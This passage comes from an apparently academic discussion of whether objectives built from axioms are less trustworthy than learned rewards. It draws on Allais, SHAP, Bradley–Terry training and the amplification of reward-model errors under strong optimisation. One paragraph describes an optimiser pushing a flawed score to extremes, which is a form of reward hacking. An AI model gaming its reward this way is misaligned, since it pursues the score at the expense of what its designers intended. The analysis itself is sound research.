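### Should axioms make an objective less trustworthy?

The earlier disputes suggest an argument for distrusting objectives that come from axioms:

1. Axioms settle cases that nobody has examined.
2. A capable optimiser seeks out extreme cases.
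3. In the past, flaws in axioms appeared only when someone built the right case.
4. So a capable optimiser may well act on a flaw before anyone has noticed it.

The premise about unexamined cases is true, but axioms determine less than it suggests. Bowling and colleagues' five axioms determine how rewards combine, not what is rewarded. A designer could satisfy all five and still reward a taxi for driving into a river. The taxi's behavior in a new situation depends largely on the reward values, which come from the designer or from data.

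The premise about optimisers is the strongest part of the argument. The cook's rule that n pinches of salt are worth 3n points is correct for one pinch. If the true value is 4n − n², the best amount is two pinches, but a machine that maximises 3n will add as much salt as it can. Halpern and colleagues point out a similar problem in language models, where strong optimisation can magnify small errors in a learned reward. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and one's reward is 0.1 too high, weak optimisation (a strength of 1) makes that response 1.1 times as likely as the other. At a strength of 100, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

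However, searching for high scores only exposes errors where something bad scores too high. An objective can also score something good too low, as average reward does with a benefit that comes only once. The machine will then pass up the benefit, and perhaps nobody will notice. Also, not all the troubling cases were extreme. The glove game has three players, and the best-known counterexample to SHAP has two inputs.

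The premise about past flaws fits Allais's gambles but not the grouping axiom, which theorists replaced without a troubling case to prompt them. These disputes can't show how often axioms fail, but they show that people can find a flaw with few resources. Allais needed only a pair of imaginary gambles, and Ge and colleagues proved, without training a language model, that a standard training method can overrule a unanimous preference.

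The main advantage of explicit axioms is that people can work out the consequences before they deploy anything, and when a consequence is unacceptable, they have a short list of assumptions to reconsider. Pitis gives a practical check for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is to see whether the ratio of two actions' probabilities changes when you add or remove other actions. The list doesn't show which assumption to change, as the taxi's limit on complaints illustrates. People also may not find a flaw in time, since almost forty years passed between Diamond's theorem and Basu and Mitra's.

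The alternative is to learn the objective from examples. One good reason to do so, given by Halpern and colleagues, is that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. But people can compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the learned reward has to extend to new responses, new prompts and people who were never asked. How it extends depends partly on the form of the reward model, which introduces axioms of its own. Bradley–Terry training, for example, assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, although the people who choose the better of two answers are never asked whether they accept it. Early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly accepted independence without seeing it in the list of axioms. A developer who switches from axioms to examples may therefore still be relying on axioms, and will find it harder to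 work out what they imply.
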